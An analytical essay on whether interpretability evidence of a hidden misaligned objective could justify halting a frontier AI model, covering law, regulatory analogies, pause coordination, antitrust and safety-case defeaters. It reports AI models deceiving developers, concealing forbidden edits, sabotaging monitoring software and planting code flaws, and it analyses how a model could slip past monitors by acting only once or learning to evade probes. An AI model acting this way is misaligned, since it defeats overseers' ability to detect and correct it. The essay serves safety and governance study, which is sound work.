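The Office is also planning a January 2027 workshop on *embedded evaluation*, which gives outside evaluators employee-like access over a long period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks when a developer may redact or delay the evaluators' reports. Its examples of useful access include training data, incident records and models that only staff use, but not weights or activations. Anyone who wants evaluators to look for hidden objectives should propose adding weights and activations to the list.

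### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on the most capable, or *frontier*, models. It gives the state no power to block a release. The closest it has to a warning system is a duty to report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.

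Most kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has already been harmed, but deception by a model does not. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, this category covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The statute also requires that the episode demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

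This definition requires the model to *do* something deceptive, so a model that only represents concealment internally, or has a standing objective it has not yet acted on, does not meet it. Internal evidence could still help show that an ambiguous action was deceptive. It did so when an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed the traces of a forbidden edit, though that episode probably did not increase catastrophic risk enough to meet the definition.

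The exclusion for evaluations creates a problem for the best strategy from earlier, which was to turn an internal finding into visible behaviour. If the researcher's team requests twenty monitoring programs to expose the model's sabotage, the gaps in those programs might convince her executives, but the company could say that this was an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and so not a reportable incident. It would be much harder to exclude the same gaps if real users had requested the programs. The exclusion is reasonable, since without it developers would have to report successful safety tests and might run fewer of them. But it means that the strongest experimental evidence may never lead to an incident report.

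The state could learn of a finding in other ways. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that developers must send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, and must not lie about such risks. A company that called the risk negligible while holding strong evidence of a hidden objective might break this rule. This duty also covers a dangerous model that never leaves the company, which a European withdrawal might miss.

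The researcher herself could most easily use the law's whistleblower protection. The law firm ZwillGen describes the standard as "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities endanger public health or safety. She could meet that standard without proving that the model is misaligned, although a label on one feature would be weak evidence. The public would probably learn little from her report, because the state's annual account of critical safety incidents will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

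New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an internal finding could have counted directly under that test. The amended act follows California's approach of disclosure and incident reports, so such a finding would face much the same obstacles in New York as in California.

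Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could ask to see internal findings, but if a company refused, the auditor could only go public or resign.

### How a cancer agency weighs mechanisms

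Regulators in other fields have long had to decide how much to trust evidence about a mechanism when evidence of harm is incomplete. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has written rules for this.

In 1994, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) placed ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals and manufacturers use to sterilise equipment, in its highest group, "carcinogenic to humans". The gas clearly caused cancer in animals, but studies of exposed workers had produced only limited evidence that it did so in people. On that evidence alone, IARC would have called it "probably carcinogenic". IARC chose the higher group because the gas reacts directly with DNA and exposed workers had damaged chromosomes in their blood cells.

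Mechanistic evidence can also lower a classification. Saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats, but in the late 1990s IARC removed it from the list of possible carcinogens after scientists showed that the mechanism in rats does not operate in people. Under the agency's current rules, strong mechanistic evidence with little evidence from people or animals normally supports only a classification of "possibly carcinogenic".

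Under a similar rule for AI, an internal finding could strengthen moderate behavioural evidence enough to support a firm conclusion, but could not support one alone. Suppose a model had occasionally weakened monitoring software and nobody could tell whether this was carelessness. If a well-tested feature for concealment was active before each of those failures but not before ordinary mistakes, that might settle the question. Greenblatt also expects internal evidence to be most persuasive when used this way.

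However, IARC works from a list of ten characteristics that known human carcinogens tend to share, such as damaging DNA or causing chronic inflammation. Interpretability researchers lack such a list because, while scientists had many confirmed carcinogens to study, there are no confirmed misaligned objectives that arose naturally. Researchers could draw up a provisional list from planted objectives, but a panel would be right to give it less weight.

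The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies hazards but does not ban them. It puts a substance in its highest group if the evidence shows that it can cause cancer, whether or not ordinary exposure is dangerous enough to stop its use. Ethylene oxide is in that group, but manufacturers still use it to sterilise about half of all sterile medical devices in the US because the alternatives do not work for many products. Similarly, even an official declaration that a model had a misaligned objective might lead to tighter controls and continued use if enough customers depended on the model.

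### How a drug regulator stops a trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a *clinical hold*, which prevents a drug trial from starting or stops one already under way. No AI regulator has an equivalent power. Before a company tests a new drug on people, it must submit its laboratory and animal results and wait 30 days. The FDA can impose a hold if volunteers would face an "unreasonable and significant risk", or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks.

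In 2009, the FDA put a hold on the biotechnology company Geron's planned trial of a treatment for spinal injuries, which used cells grown from embryonic stem cells, after small cysts appeared in treated animals. No patient had received the treatment, and the FDA did not have to show that the cysts would occur in people or harm them. The FDA lifted the hold in 2010, after Geron ran another animal study and developed better tests of its cells.

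A feature that nobody can explain is much like those cysts. Under a comparable rule, an AI regulator could hold a release because the developer had not supplied enough information, and the researcher's finding would be enough to justify the hold even if misalignment were fairly unlikely. The developer would then have a strong reason to fund experiments that could clear the model. The AI Act's emergency block, by contrast, requires an apparent infringement.

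Two differences between drugs and AI models count against copying the rule directly. The Geron hold lasted most of a year, longer than a frontier model usually stays at the frontier, so AI developers would fight a similar hold much harder. A regulator could shorten holds by setting tight deadlines for its own decisions. The second difference is harder to address. Drug companies have to submit animal studies, so they can't avoid a hold by declining to look for cysts, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 specifically requires a developer to examine a model's internals. If only developers that looked could face a hold, the rule would penalize the careful ones. It would therefore need to require every developer to run a minimum set of tests on its models' internals and submit the results.

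### What a court or expert panel would ask

If a developer challenged a halt in court, the two sides would soon be arguing about the interpretability method behind it. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, US federal judges consider whether experts have tested a technique and published it for review, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether other specialists accept it. European courts have no identical list, but an expert panel would ask much the same questions.

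The error rate would be the weakest point in a regulator's case. The regulator would have to state how often the method flags sound models of the same size that were trained and questioned in the same way. The best available figures come from tests on models with planted objectives or models that researchers told to lie, and those figures change sharply with the setting. The developer's lawyers could also cite the sandbagging game, in which auditors wrongly accused clean models.

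The regulator's opponents would probably mention the polygraph too. In 1998, the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, noting that experts disagreed about whether it was reliable. A probe for deception has a similar weakness, because it also infers a lie from a signal that can have other causes. The regulator would have a stronger case if it presented the probe as a way to decide which of the model's work to inspect, and then presented the faults that engineers found there.

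Replication raises a problem specific to interpretability. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose interpretability as a source of evidence for audits, certification and insurance, but they warn of "explanation theater", a compelling explanation that fails under scrutiny. They also cite work suggesting that several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well, and that sparse autoencoders do not find consistent features from one training run to the next. A second team might therefore fail to find the "concealing intentions" feature even if the first team was right.

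A panel should therefore ask the second team to reproduce the predictions rather than the feature. The team would get the same model and a new set of tasks, build its own tools, and record which outputs it expected to contain sabotage before anyone checked them. If both teams independently picked out the same faulty programs, their different names for what they found would matter much less.

None of this is possible without access to the model's weights. European evaluators can now demand them, but California's SB 53 gives outside experts no comparable right. The developer would also have to preserve the exact version of the model, since even slight retraining can change a feature's effects. It would need to keep the interpretability tool, the alarm threshold and a record of how many features the first team searched.

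The officials would also have to understand the evidence well enough to take responsibility for the decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that a decision-maker should show that she can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. She should also record what she does not understand and whether it matters. They tried the scheme on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet used it to test real decision-makers.

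An official who passed such a test on the researcher's finding could name the result that would change her mind, such as programs that are just as faulty when the feature is inactive. The test would also help an official who wanted to dismiss the finding, because she would have to say which innocent explanation she accepted and what it predicted.

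## Whether competitors and rival states would follow

Suppose the researcher's company stops the release, either because its executives believe her or because a regulator orders it to. Its competitors will still have models to sell. If their training produces the same misaligned objective, the halt removes only one of several dangerous models, and customers will buy one of the others.

A competitor's executives will want to know whether the finding is true, whether it applies to their own model, and whether everyone else will stop if they do. Their interpretability staff could judge the evidence better than most regulators, but they can't see the other company's activations and have to rely on what it chooses to publish.

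Whether a finding of misalignment applies to competitors' models depends mostly on what caused the misalignment. Each training run arranges a model's internal directions differently, so competitors cannot use the feature a researcher found in her company's model to locate the problem in their own. If her team traces the feature to a faulty training task that only her company uses, competitors can reasonably ignore the finding. If the cause is something all the companies do, such as rewarding work that merely satisfies a monitor, they may all have the problem. Her company's executives could delay a launch without knowing the cause, but competitors probably won't delay theirs until the cause is known.

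These doubts compound. A competitor might accept the 16% risk from the earlier example but think there is only a 50% chance that its own training produced the same flaw. The finding would then imply an 8% risk for its own model.

### Two developers and one possible flaw

Even if everyone believes the evidence, each developer still has to worry about what the others will do. The numbers in the following example are invented. Two developers have models that share a flaw with probability $p$. If the flaw is present, any developer that continues causes a loss of 50 to both. If it is absent and only one developer continues, that developer gets 10 and the one that pauses gets 0. If it is absent and both continue, each gets 4. If both pause, each gets 3 whether or not the flaw is present. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

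| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | $3$ | $-50p$ |
| **Continue** | $10-60p$ | $4-54p$ |

Both developers do better by pausing together than by racing if $3 > 4-54p$, which holds when $p$ is above about 2%. But a developer whose rival has paused can get $10-60p$ by continuing, so it will keep to the pause only if $3 \ge 10-60p$, which requires $p$ to be at least about 12%. Between about 2% and 12%, both would gain from a joint pause, but each would be tempted to break it.

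When $p$ is above 12%, mutual pausing is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium for any $p$ below 100%. If the rival continues, a shared flaw will do its damage even if the developer pauses, so pausing only gives up the income the developer would earn if the flaw were absent.

Better evidence therefore helps, but each developer also needs assurance about the other. Let $q$ be a developer's confidence that its rival will pause. When $p$ is above about 12%, pausing is the better choice if

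$$q > \frac{4(1-p)}{56p-3}.$$

At a 16% risk, pausing makes sense only if the developer is at least 56% confident that its rival will pause too. That threshold falls to 20% at a 30% risk and to 8% at a 50% risk, so strong evidence of misalignment can make up for a lack of trust. At an 8% risk, the figure for the doubtful competitor above, pausing does not make sense even if the developer is certain that its rival will pause.

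Real developers have more than one rival, which makes it harder to be sure that all of them would pause. If each of five rivals would independently pause with 90% probability, there is only a 59% chance that all five would. The example also assumes that each developer fully counts its own share of the loss, but executives under commercial pressure may not.

### Why a warning can look self-serving

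Alaga and Schuett (2023) point out in *Coordinated pausing* that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger an industry-wide pause to hold back its competitors, and that developers who are behind might trigger one to catch up. So whether the researcher's company is ahead or behind, a suspicious rival can think of a motive for its warning.

After Anthropic and OpenAI called in September 2026 for a slowdown, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused them of forming a duopoly. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he called their request for an exemption from competition law a pretext for building a cartel.

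In the example, a developer that knows its model is sound would gain from announcing a false flaw if it secretly continued while its rival stopped. It would then get 10, compared with 4 from racing. If it really stopped and persuaded its rival to stop too, it would get only 3. The rival should therefore check the halt as carefully as the finding. A halt is more convincing if it covers the company's own staff as well as its customers, since a developer that goes on using a model internally can keep much of its advantage.

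A company could halt deployment at its own expense and still be dishonest about why. A market leader with long customer contracts might do better in a joint pause than in a race, so it could have a commercial motive to stop even if its evidence of misalignment were weak. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted expensive delays, but a rival would need more than a company's willingness to lose money to believe its claim that a model's activations show misalignment.

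### Letting other people check

When a company publishes a transcript, competitors can read what the model did and judge the evidence for themselves. Anthropic released the full transcript of Claude Mythos 5's break-in so that others could build on its analysis. Competitors are less able to judge an internal finding from a few recorded activations, because the company chose which ones to release.

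Outside investigators can avoid this problem. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. This wide access matters because an investigator who sees only what a company selects cannot tell what was left out. The initial eight weeks can be extended by mutual agreement, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. Preparing for an outside investigation can also be useful. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic came across transcripts that its first search had missed and found the fourth incident in them.

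An investigator that could also examine the model itself could tell competitors whether the researcher's predictions held up, without showing them the weights.

Regular disclosure would make any single warning look less opportunistic. OpenAI introduced a misalignment reporting framework in September 2026, and Anthropic is establishing a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' alignment, with criteria for what it reports and when. Such schemes would build the most trust between rivals if they required companies to report internal findings as well as incidents, including findings that turned out to be harmless. A company that had already published twenty false alarms under the same rules would be harder to accuse of timing its next warning to hurt a competitor.

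A rival would be most persuaded by evidence from its own model. Developers already base behavioural tests on each other's failures. Anthropic built one evaluation around parts of the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, then ran the evaluation on Claude models. If a company found misalignment in its model's internals, it could publish its prompts, labelled examples and successful predictions. The rival could then build a probe for its own model and test whether similar predictions held.

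Suppose the rival starts with an estimate of 8% and runs a test that detects the flaw half the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. A positive result would raise its estimate to about 30%, and it would then need only 20% confidence that the other developer will stay paused to pause as well. A negative result would lower the estimate to about 5%, and the rival would continue. Inviting replication is therefore a real risk for the announcing company, which is a good reason to take the invitation seriously.

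A negative result from a competitor's model would not disprove the original finding, since models can differ in how strongly they show the same fault. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. The difference between two companies' models could easily be larger.

Rivals will probably prefer to run such tests themselves. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which having AI companies scrutinise one another was among the least popular proposals, although more respondents agreed with it than disagreed.

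### A scheme for pausing together

Alaga and Schuett propose a procedure for stopping several developers at once. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones and notifies the other developers, who pause comparable work. The developer and outside experts then investigate the failure and add safeguards. Work resumes once the models pass a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

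They describe four ways to run this procedure:

- Developers pause voluntarily under public pressure.
- Developers sign a contract to pause, with penalties for breaking it.
- Developers hire the same auditor, which tests every model, notifies the others of a failure and decides when work can resume.
- The law requires tests and pauses, and a regulator enforces them.

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require developers to pause, but they find the shared auditor especially promising because it is both useful and fairly realistic. The auditor would also provide the assurance missing from the two-developer example, because it would tell each company that the other had stopped. But developers would need to trust the auditor a lot, since a wrong decision could cost them billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to accept that risk only if the tests are reasonably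 objective and their main competitors take part.

Interpretability findings do not fit this scheme well. Alaga and Schuett designed the trigger for dangerous capabilities, and although they say alignment tests could also serve, they leave the details to later work. A capability test produces something the auditor can show to everyone, such as a working cyberattack, but an interpretability finding produces a probability, and developers would have to agree beforehand on how high it must be. They would also have to agree on which models are "similar" enough to stop, a question Alaga and Schuett leave open even for capabilities.

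One objection in 2023 was that interpretability research was too slow to be practical during a pause. Anthropic has since used it in an investigation that took weeks, which weakens the objection, but the results were not strong enough for several companies to decide from them when to restart. Developers whose models had passed would also push to resume before the others.

### The antitrust problem

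American competition law makes it legally risky for rival AI companies to give one another the assurance they need that the others will slow down too. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If the court decided that restricting output was its only purpose, the agreement would be illegal whatever its safety benefits. An agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different to a court.

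Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have made their own position difficult by calling for a slowdown instead of common safety procedures. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. Lawrence has a point if a disaster would shut the industry down, but a judge would want evidence that a disaster was likely, and an ambiguous feature would provide little.

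*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have filed a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. A public promise to stop if others do would reassure rivals, but plaintiffs would also quote it as evidence of an agreement.

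Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to reduce the legal risk. Developers could commit to pausing independently, without discussing it, and have an auditor share the results of failed tests. They could also warn others of a danger without mentioning their own plans to pause. This may keep them out of court, but it also withholds the information that makes pausing worthwhile in the example. A company would face the least legal interference if it published its evidence, halted on its own and let competitors draw their own conclusions.

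An exemption would be a better solution if the government granted one. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration suspects them of protecting their market position. A narrow exemption for sharing evidence and pausing for a few weeks while an auditor checks it would be easier to defend.

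Officials have good reason to be careful, because developers who agreed on a common safety standard could also agree not to exceed it. The European Commission once fined carmakers about a billion dollars for a similar agreement. They had worked together on cleaner engines, then agreed not to clean emissions beyond the legal minimum.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposes slowing AI development rather than imposing a moratorium. According to Holland & Knight, he wants evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, much as supervisors sit inside large banks. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits. For instance, a model that could reliably exploit software flaws by itself might have to meet alignment requirements before its developer went further. The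 companies could also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Eventually, other governments would join under a system of inspections.

Anthropic adopted the first step alone, which avoids the antitrust problem because it requires no agreement between competitors. The evaluators could still provide assurance if the same organisations worked inside several companies. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. He was responding to AI's growing role in its own development and to the attack on Hugging Face, rather than to anything researchers had found in a model's activations.

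Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the call. According to Clubic, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers will not buy a dangerous product. That may be true of faults customers can see, but a hidden objective in a model that behaves well would not deter them. Companies therefore have little market incentive to correct the model in the researcher's case.

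Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. Developers would agree on limits that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a "concrete milestone", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports. The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

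$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions.

Under Pachocki's plan, developers would slow down until interpretability had improved enough for them to understand their models sufficiently well, whether or not anyone had shown that a model was misaligned. Every company would face the same limit, so the plan avoids the question of whether one company's finding applies to another's model.

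But perplexity does not reveal a model's goals, and further training can make a model better at reasoning without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so they would need a common unit. They would also need a shared set of texts that nobody had trained on. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. Altman endorsed the idea and, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, called for shared norms on how developers evaluate such models. The Information predicts in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

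### The United States and China

A rival state has all of a rival company's doubts and also suspects that a warning is a trick. In September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

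On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could be more useful for an interpretability finding than the incident channel, because a suspicious feature is not an incident. A government could share the method for finding such a feature without giving away a model, and Chinese developers could then test their own models in private. Several of these developers also publish their models' weights, so American researchers could look for the same flaw without asking permission.

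The commitments reported from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would not require either country to halt a model because of evidence that it was misaligned. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Chinese state media quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*).

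Politics would make an American warning to slow down hard for Chinese officials to believe. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their technological lead, and the US tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China three days before the summit. Chinese officials would have good reason to wonder whether the warning was another way of keeping China behind. They could also doubt that American developers would stop, because Trump has rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

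American officials have the opposite fear, that China would catch up during a pause. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought this concern was overblown, partly because American pauses would be short and export controls limited China's access to chips. They also thought Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models, which now looks wrong. A country with a lead of several months could probably still keep it through a pause of a few weeks, but it might lose it over a series of pauses.

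In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, gives a more general reason for pessimism. A country can benefit from AI in secret, whereas it usually has to reveal a weapon of mass destruction to deter anyone. Antra also believes that a large amount of computing power is already untracked, and doubts that limits on training could last more than three or four years. This is a serious objection to a long moratorium, but the argument is informal and the time estimate is a guess. A halt to investigate one finding might need only a few months.

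### The ozone comparison

The protection of the ozone layer is the most encouraging case of rivals acting on a danger that people could not see. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. Ultraviolet light would break the gases apart high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production.

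The dates fit Greenblatt's view if the mechanism corresponds to an internal finding and the ozone hole to visible harm. For eleven years governments had evidence of the mechanism but took only partial measures, such as American restrictions on CFCs in spray cans. They signed the treaty two years after the hole became public. But they had signed a framework agreement on ozone shortly before the hole became public, and scientists had not firmly established that CFCs caused the hole when the treaty was signed. The earlier chemistry gave governments a ready explanation for the hole. An internal finding might similarly speed up the response to a later incident, even if nobody stopped development when the finding was first announced.

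The comparison fails in ways that matter to a rival. Chlorine from one company's CFCs does the same damage as chlorine from another's, so no manufacturer could argue, as an AI developer could, that the finding did not apply to its product. Manufacturers could also develop and sell substitutes, but a developer that withdraws its best model has no equally capable safe one to offer. Governments did not expect CFCs to determine the outcome of a war. Thirteen years passed between the publication of the mechanism and the treaty, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months.

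The treaty's restrictions on trade in CFCs with countries outside it would still be worth copying, because they made refusing to join less attractive. In the two-developer example, a penalty that cut the reward for continuing alone from 10 to 3 would make a joint pause stable at any risk above zero. To stop a race that had already begun, the penalty would also have to cancel the reward of 4 that each developer gets by racing. States could use access to advanced chips as similar leverage, but the US currently restricts access to preserve its lead and has not offered to relax those restrictions in return for a pause that both sides could verify.

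## Interpretability arguments in safety cases and what defeats them

A company can also use interpretability to argue for launching a model. Suppose the team in the hypothetical explains its suspicious feature and finds nothing else worrying. The executives will want to tell regulators, customers and rivals that their researchers looked inside the model and found no hidden objective. Companies usually make that claim in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and the aerospace, car and healthcare industries have since adopted them.

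### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that could be true or false, and *evidence* is a record or test result that bears on it. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI framework for putting test results directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why those results would rule the risk out.

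The researcher's company might choose as its top claim that the model has no hidden objective that would lead it to cause serious harm while customers and staff use it over the next six months. Four claims could support this one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model little reason to acquire such an objective | Reviewers found no training task that rewarded concealment or gaining power, and similar earlier models showed no such objective in heavy use |
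| The model's activations show no sign of one | The team searched 2,000 varied tasks and explained every suspicious feature, and its tools had found planted objectives in test models |
| The model does not behave as if it had one | Audits and monitored use by staff turned up nothing, even when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of tests |
| The model could not have hidden one from these checks | Monitors usually caught it when researchers asked it to complete a secret side task |

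The argument is that an objective capable of causing serious harm would influence the model in many situations, and a model that is bad at hiding things would reveal some of that influence. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 follows much the same outline, and Anthropic says none of the report's claims would be enough alone.

A *defeater* is a reason that, if true, means the evidence no longer supports a claim in a safety case. It doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. At least five defeaters threaten this case.

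### The tools miss part of the computation

Neel Nanda, one of the founders of modern interpretability research, rejects his earlier view that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). The earlier view is attractive because a deceptive model can write whatever people want to read, but its internal processes should be much harder to fake. He thinks supporters of this view judge interpretability more leniently than behavioural tests. Interpretability methods produce errors, and researchers have no ground truth to compare their results with. It is also very hard to prove that deception is absent, since a team that understood 99% of a model could still have missed the part that mattered.

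Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems. He is not very confident about what future research could achieve, especially if AI systems do much of it. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, because its errors may differ from those of other methods.

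One reader replied that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out any deception in the rest. Another answered that explanations so far had accounted for at most about 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models they covered. Natural language autoencoders do better by their own measure, but still leave 20 to 40% of the variation in activations unexplained. A good reconstruction can also carry unnoticed information, for instance in the exact strength of each feature.

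A different reader made a better point in favour of interpretability. Companies train the outputs of their products much harder than researchers train those of experimental models, so asking a model about its goals may work well in experiments but badly on a product that has learned to sound friendly. The product's activations may therefore be more reliable than its answers.

The company could partly answer this defeater by running its model on reconstructed activations alone and showing that it performed equally well. That would suggest that the tools capture most of the relevant computation, though not that the team has labelled it correctly. A more practical answer is to make a narrower claim. Anthropic says that its interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on Opus 4.6 and would probably, though not certainly, have caught a misaligned goal that was active in a broad variety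 of contexts. The team would need to find only one of the many traces such a goal would leave. To support this narrower claim, the company should plant goals that act just as broadly and report how often its tools find them.

### The objective is inactive in the contexts tested

Anthropic does not make the same claim about goals that appear only in particular contexts, and thinks its investigation of Opus 4.6 would probably have missed any that were inactive in the situations it studied. In its risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats this dependence on context as a matter of degree. It suggests measuring the *coherence* of a model's misalignment as the fraction of possible inputs that would produce misaligned computation, as judged with perfect interpretability. A higher fraction makes the model more dangerous but also makes its misalignment easier to detect.

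Suppose an objective is active in one context in 10,000. A search of 2,000 independently chosen contexts would miss it with probability $0.9999^{2000}$, or about 82%. If customers then used the model in a million such contexts, the objective would be active in about 100 of them.

Anthropic tested a case of this kind by training a model to put flaws into code only after the model had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed the problem, even though Anthropic had not trained the model to hide it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unplanned case. When staff began using a model built for very long tasks, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and then restored access to a limited group.

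To answer this defeater, the company should draw its test contexts from real use and state which uses the safety case covers. Anthropic points out that its flawed coding model would have done no harm given how staff currently work, but a new tool or way of organising tasks could have triggered the behaviour. A safety case should therefore lapse when the pattern of use changes.

Monitoring during use is another safeguard, and Anthropic's monitoring did catch the flawed coding model. But one of its arguments for relying on monitoring is weaker than it looks. Anthropic expects that a model that attempted sabotage once would probably do so again, which would give monitors several chances. Suppose a model has $n$ good opportunities and takes each with probability $p$. Its chance of acting exactly once is highest when $p=1/n$, and is then

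$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}.$$

This falls towards 37% as $n$ grows, so the model has about a 63% chance of either never acting or acting at least twice. However, more than half of that 63% is the chance that it never acts. If it does act, there is about a 58% chance that it acts only once. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to choose exactly the right rate, but this doesn't necessarily help, because a model that acted more rarely would be even more likely to act only once if it acted at all.

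A single attempt could be enough if the model knew how to avoid the monitor. The monitor caught most attacks in Anthropic's tests, but almost none that used the best strategy a METR staff member found in three weeks of trying to defeat it. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to discover and reliably exploit such weaknesses without being told about them.

### The team tuned its detector on planted objectives

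The company's evidence that its tools work comes from tests on models with objectives that researchers planted, which may be unlike any that arise naturally. One response is to test the tools on models whose misalignment developed more realistically. Anthropic has done this with four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that it made subtly misaligned using realistic variants of its normal training. Its automated audit rated all four less aligned than comparison models. A brief human review found deception in all four that would have triggered a major investigation in a real product.

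This is better evidence than finding another planted quirk, such as a fondness for chocolate, but it has three limits. The audit examined behaviour, so we can infer little from its success about tools that read activations. The human review also found milder concerning behaviour in the comparison models, which Anthropic attributes to how it had trained them. And the models were weaker than the ones Anthropic now sells. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it had not fully repeated these exercises with its newest tools or on its most capable models.

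A convincing answer would have to include tools that examine a model's internals. A separate team could prepare models with several kinds of misalignment, some planted and some produced by flawed rewards, along with aligned models with harmless oddities. The interpretability team would fix its alarm threshold beforehand and report both missed cases and false positives. If its results were nearly as good on the misalignment produced by flawed rewards as on the planted kind, it would be more reasonable to expect the tools to work on a real product.

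### Training has taught the model to evade the detector

If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe raises an alarm, the model may learn to avoid the alarm while keeping its misaligned objective. Even without training on the probe directly, a developer who keeps changing the training data until the alarms stop may have selected a version of the model whose misalignment the probe can't detect.

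Anthropic tries to prevent this by keeping its main monitoring separate from its repairs. It says it does not train models against monitors that read activations. When monitoring reveals a problem, staff build a small separate test that reproduces it, use that test to develop a remedy, and train on a third set of data. They then use the original monitoring as a final check, which the model has not been trained to pass. This is sensible, though a company that retrained after every failed check would gradually lose the benefit.

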